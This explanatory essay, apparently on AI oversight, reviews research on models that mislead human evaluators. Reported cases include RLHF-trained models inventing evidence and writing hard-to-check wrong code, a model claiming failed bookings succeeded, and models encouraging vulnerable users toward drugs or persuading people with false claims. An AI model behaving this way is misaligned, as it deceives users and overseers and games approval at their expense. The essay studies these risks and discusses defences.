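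If the rater had seen only A and B, we could tell from the ratings that a working program is worth 5, but not what the rater thinks of flaws. A flaw could be worth −4, 0 or +10, and the formula would predict the same two ratings. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. To find it, they take every change in the worths that leaves all the predicted ratings the same, and calculate how it changes the true values. Here, changing the worth of a flaw by any amount leaves both predicted ratings at 5 but changes the true value of B by that amount. A system trained on a solution that gives flaws a positive worth might learn to add them.

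Program C removes the ambiguity, because any change in how much a flaw counts would now change C's predicted rating. This works even though the rater still misses the flaw in B. Raters can miss some problems as long as they recognise each kind often enough for their ratings to show how much they mind it.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a developer can use a substitute for the true model of the rater's beliefs. A substitute "covers" the true model if it can reproduce both the ratings and the true values for any worths the rater might have.

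Suppose the developer's model distinguishes flaws that expose data from flaws that let an attacker change data, while the rater thinks of both as flaws. The developer's model covers the rater's, because it can give both kinds of flaw a worth of −4 and get every rating and true value right. A model whose only feature is "works" does not cover the rater's, because it would have to predict the same rating for A and C.

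The extra detail can bring the ambiguity back. If the flaws in B and C both expose data, the ratings give no information about flaws that let an attacker change data, and the ambiguity remains until the rater recognises one of those too. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. But if the covering model has none, any worths that reproduce the ratings will also give the true values.

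One proposal is to model the rater's beliefs using two versions of a capable AI. The first is given the full record of what happened, and its internal activity supplies the actual features. The second is given only what the rater saw, and it stands in for the rater's beliefs about those features. The developer uses the ratings and the second version to estimate how much each feature is worth, then applies those values to the features from the first.

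It is hard to make the second version miss what a person would miss. When the rater lacks information, as with the robot hand, withholding the same information from the AI may be enough. When the rater has all the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. Prompting may not work, since telling strong models to act as weak students hardly changed their scores in the exam research. An AI may also imitate a person's answers without its internal activity changing to match. The proposal is purely theoretical, and its guarantees depend on knowing the ratings exactly and on being able to add the worths together.

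### Saying what a person would conclude

An AI that understands people's beliefs well may learn to repeat them instead of reporting what it knows. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in 2021.

Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about programs, such as whether one has a security flaw. They want it to report what it has worked out from the code, but it could instead learn to predict what a human reviewer would conclude. When the reviewer would reach the same conclusion as the AI, both strategies give the same answer, so training can't distinguish them. They give different answers when the AI finds a flaw that the reviewer would miss. If that reviewer also supplied the training answers, training would penalise the AI for reporting the flaw.

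High agreement with people is ambiguous evidence about an AI overseer, because an AI that perfectly predicted reviewers' conclusions would always agree with them and never reveal an error they had missed. That ability is exactly what someone needs to forecast human judgement, but it doesn't show whether a program is safe. Developers should at least ask the AI separately whether there is a flaw and whether a reviewer would find it.

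Planted errors can help here too. If one team hides a flaw in program B and another reviews it, the developers know the right answer even if the reviewers don't. An AI that reports only what reviewers would find will fail this test when they miss the flaw. But the test can't cover flaws that no person knows how to plant or recognise, and those worry researchers most as AI becomes more capable than its overseers.

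### Predicting which research experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict expert judgements in AI safety research. Part of that research is choosing which projects to pursue, which is hard to automate because nobody can look up the right answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other proposal and reported strong confidence. The models had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

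Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% agreement, and the weakest model scored about 41%. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so even the best result is only narrowly better than guessing. Other experienced researchers would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. That estimate comes from comparing scores often given by different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

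The human baseline is high partly because of how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Before the discussions, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. Even a perfect forecaster of individual opinions would struggle to show its skill on such labels. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, so the discussions did more than average out opinions. Teams that collect human ratings for training could use the same method.

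Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The instructions asked judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did so anyway. Removing the question improved their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

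More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but did not reliably help the other models tested. Strong general ability was not enough either, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

### How good does the predictor have to be?

A forecast no better than chance does little harm if it is only used to choose which answers get a second check. In the example with 25 checks, a random ranking would still reach 2 of the 8 wrong answers on average. A ranking that puts a missed error above a sound answer 60% of the time would reach about 3, assuming the scores for both kinds of answer follow bell curves of equal width. To reach 5, it would have to do so about 78% of the time. A ranking does real harm only if it tends to put missed errors near the bottom. This could happen if the same AI wrote and ranked the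 answers, since it might be most confident where it was most wrong.

Choosing explanations is riskier, because the highest of many forecasts is likely to be a large overestimate. Suppose 20 explanations differ in how many mistakes they help people catch, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow bell curves, the explanation with the highest forecast will look about 30 points better than average but actually be only about 3 points better. That is still an improvement, and an overseer could test the top few on real people. But a developer who used the same forecasts as a training target would reward the model for producing explanations that the forecasts overrate.

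Correcting ratings requires more accurate predictions than the other uses. In the example with three programs, a developer who wrongly thought the rater had noticed the flaw in B would value flawed programs at 3 instead of 1. The opposite mistake may be worse, because if the AI wrongly predicts that a rater overlooked something, the correction replaces a sound human judgement with the AI's error. It is safer to use the prediction to show the rater what they may have missed and ask them to rate the program again.

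## Does the same ability make manipulation easier?

An overseer who can predict which false answers reviewers will accept can send those answers for a second check, but someone who wants to mislead reviewers can use the same prediction to choose a false answer.

Suppose a model has drafted five false answers to a question, and 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of readers would approve of them, respectively. If the model picked one at random, 40% of readers would approve on average. If it could predict approval perfectly, it would always pick the last answer, and 60% would approve. If it found the best answer half the time and otherwise picked at random, 50% would approve on average, so even a mediocre predictor would increase approval of false answers.

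If we add a sixth answer that is true but complicated, and 50% of readers would approve of it, anyone who chose by predicted approval alone would still pick the false answer that 60% approve of. They would do so even if they had no wish to deceive.

A person can make this kind of choice on purpose, like a scammer who has a model draft twenty messages and sends the one the model rates most likely to work. A model could also do it on purpose, by giving whichever account of its work a reviewer is most likely to believe. It can also happen in training without anyone intending deceit, as when raters rewarded the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball. Deliberate use by a model is the least studied of the three. In the experiments below that involve a hidden goal, the researchers supplied the goal.

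### Training on approval

The best-known evidence of unintended deceit comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge whether each reading answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

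| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs that people approved, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The abstract gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, both increases are about 60%. The models' answers were hardly more correct than before.

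The programming reward served as a prediction of whether people would approve a program. People in a pilot study had checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed two such tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than correctness did (0.49). After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator tried. On the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

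Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they call major bugs in the code. During training, the program cut the passages so short that about 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

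They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer version of Llama and had it reason before answering. Training now raised its accuracy to over 70%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they doubt that the bugs explain most of the effect on programming.

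Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long document and that many training systems shorten their inputs. They added that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Their critics point out that the paper doesn't mention these design choices.

The reply is only partly convincing. Judges who can't check the source are a realistic problem, but a developer would not normally hide most of a passage from the model that has to answer questions about it. Seeing so little of the passage, the model had few ways to earn reward except by sounding right. The experiment is decent evidence that a model trained this way misleads people, but it tells us little about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

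Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say commercial systems trained on user feedback have already done so. Micah Carroll, one of Chandna's co-authors, had co-led a study of such training, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

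In another scenario, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. The vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent, which real people rarely say about themselves, but the researchers report that the effect did not require these cues. No real users took part, so the results show what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how often that happens in practice.

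Later work tested whether people also prefer what a simulated audience rewards. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over customers, voters and social media users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Undesirable content, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training.

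When real people compared one model's sales pitches from before and after training, they preferred the later ones 56.2% of the time, about as often as the simulated customers had (55.9%). Misrepresentation in these pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to explain the preference, so most of the added appeal must have come from something else.

### Choosing what will change people's minds

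The closest real equivalent of the five-answer example is an experiment on political opinions published in *Science*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 76,977 British adults, in which models tried to persuade people of a position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

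The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. Then, at each turn, another model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. With open models, this raised the average shift by 2.3 points. A Llama model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o from 2024. A small group with little money could therefore use this method.

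With leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, and one of the two studies that tested them found none. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may be too similar for the choice to matter much. Similarly, if between 38% and 42% of readers would approve each of the five false answers, choosing with perfect predictions could raise approval by only two points over choosing at random.

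Methods that made the models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness cut the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most effective instruction was to argue with facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But under that instruction, only 62% of claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive conditions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

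The false claims themselves may not have been what persuaded people. A Llama model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

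People are unlikely to correct for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener thought the speaker had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Training a system on these listeners' ratings would therefore have done little to discourage false claims.

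The same experiments compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Against the same debaters after they had been coached, AI had no advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, so its advantage seems to depend largely on how much it can write. Five to ten months after a single conversation, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though repeated conversations might have a larger lasting effect.

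Changing someone's mind with relevant and accurate facts doesn't exploit any error, so none of this is manipulation in itself. But the results show how effective a manipulator's tools could be.

Studies disagree about how much personalisation helps AI persuade people, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener's weaknesses. In the *Science* study, giving models personal information about the listener increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it knew its opponent's demographic details. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for charity raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did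 worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results may differ because researchers personalise messages in different ways, some using demographic details and others using a person's initial views.

The survey experiments showed that models predict average reactions much better than individual ones, so the penalty for a wrong guess matters. For now, a manipulator may do better by sending everyone the same strong message than by tailoring messages to each person.

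### Tricks that need no forecast

A model can also produce manipulative designs without predicting how anyone will react, perhaps because its training data contains so many of them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models write the code for 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts and membership forms. Four interaction designers checked the parts against a published list of deceptive designs and found at least one such design in 55.8% of them and two or more in 30.6%.

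Telling the models to maximise business measures such as sales raised the share of outputs with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points, compared with giving no such goal. Telling them to follow usability rules lowered it by only 5.8 points. In a second experiment with 216 parts, a prompt about human values reduced deceptive designs more than a direct instruction to avoid them did.

The designers counted features of the pages, but no shoppers used the pages, so the study doesn't show how many people would buy something they didn't want. One of the features, a cart with no way to remove an item, could be carelessness rather than a trick. Many chatbot users in Shi and colleagues' study mistook subtle manipulation for help, so a shop owner who asked a model for a page might not notice such designs either.

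### Does an imperfect forecast favour the manipulator?

One argument for pessimism is that a manipulator needs to succeed only once, while an overseer has to catch every error. The next table tests this argument with invented numbers, assuming the attempts are independent.

| | Without a forecast | With a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer's chance of success with each message | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten messages | 89% | 97% |
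| An overseer's chance of catching each error | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of catching all of ten errors | 11% | 35% |

The scammer is far more likely than the overseer to succeed in both columns, but the forecast improves the overseer's chances more. At other starting rates, the forecast helps the scammer more. If the scammer's success rate rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one success nearly doubles, from 10% to 18%, while an overseer who goes from catching 20% of errors to 30% still has almost no chance of catching all ten. The argument shows that the overseer has the harder job, but it doesn't show that forecasts make that job harder.

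There are better reasons to think that manipulators gain more than overseers. Someone sending a message to a million people only needs to know which version works best on average, and models are good at ranking messages by their average effect. An overseer needs to know which particular errors reviewers will miss, and researchers have hardly tested whether models can predict that. Manipulators also get better feedback, because clicks and donations quickly show whether a forecast was right, while overseers don't find out about an error nobody noticed unless they planted it themselves.

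The main reason for optimism is that models' forecasts of how a conversation will change someone's beliefs are poor. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In most versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Four models, all now old, then read each conversation and predicted how strongly the person would hold a related belief afterwards. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46.

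The models' average errors ranged from 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. People's beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of about 16. Personal profiles clearly improved the forecasts of only one of the four models. The models also had an easier task than a manipulator who has to choose what to say next, because they had read the whole conversation.

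A manipulator who relies on poor forecasts runs the same risk as an overseer choosing explanations, that the forecast overrates the option it ranks highest. Suppose the predictor is right about four of the false answers but predicts that 70% of readers will approve the one that only 20% would, because it gives weight to fake references that readers recognize as fake. A manipulator who trusts the predictor will choose that answer and do half as well as by picking at random.

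However, at least some of what the predictors favoured also worked on real people in the experiments that tested this. The reward model in the *Science* study made open models more persuasive, people preferred the sales pitches that simulated customers had rewarded, and evaluators approved more of the wrong programs from a model trained on two simple tests. The gains were mostly small, and the reward model drew on thousands of real reactions. But a determined manipulator could try the best few messages on real people and drop the ones that fail. The predictor's errors therefore protect people less against such a manipulator than against someone who never checks the results.

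### Measuring beliefs and limiting the reward

Developers can reduce the incentive to mislead by measuring what people believe after reading an answer, as well as whether they approve of it. In the five-answer example, the false answer does well on thumbs-up ratings because 60% of readers like it. Asking those readers a factual question afterwards would show that the answer had misled them. Someone has to know the correct response to that question, so this works best on material with known answers or planted errors.

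Looking for manipulative language is easier than measuring how far people's beliefs moved, but it is a poor substitute. Shen and colleagues applied nine scores from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion to their conversations. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with belief change, at 0.14.

Google DeepMind found a similar gap in a much larger study. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone.

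In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy. Results differed between topics, and between India and the other two countries, so findings about British voters may not apply to Indian investors. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should count manipulative techniques anyway, because trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs them even when it fails.

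Developers can also limit how far they optimise for predicted reactions. Where they can check answers directly, they can reward correctness instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues did this, the wrong answers that remained misled people far less often. They can also withhold information about the rater from the model. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor manipulation to that person as it can to a user it is talking to.

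Filtering the training data is less dependable. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in some scenarios. But in the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in conversations with users who wanted to harm themselves or others. It also improved scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

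Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems only in serious cases. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Akbulut and colleagues stress that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

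A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking essential medication might meet these conditions. An online shopping cart with no way to remove an item probably would not, nor would a false answer that misleads readers about something trivial. The harm condition is also difficult to test before a product is released, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. The DeepMind team used small stakes instead, for example by testing whether people would give up part of a few-dollar bonus to try a supplement that did not exist.
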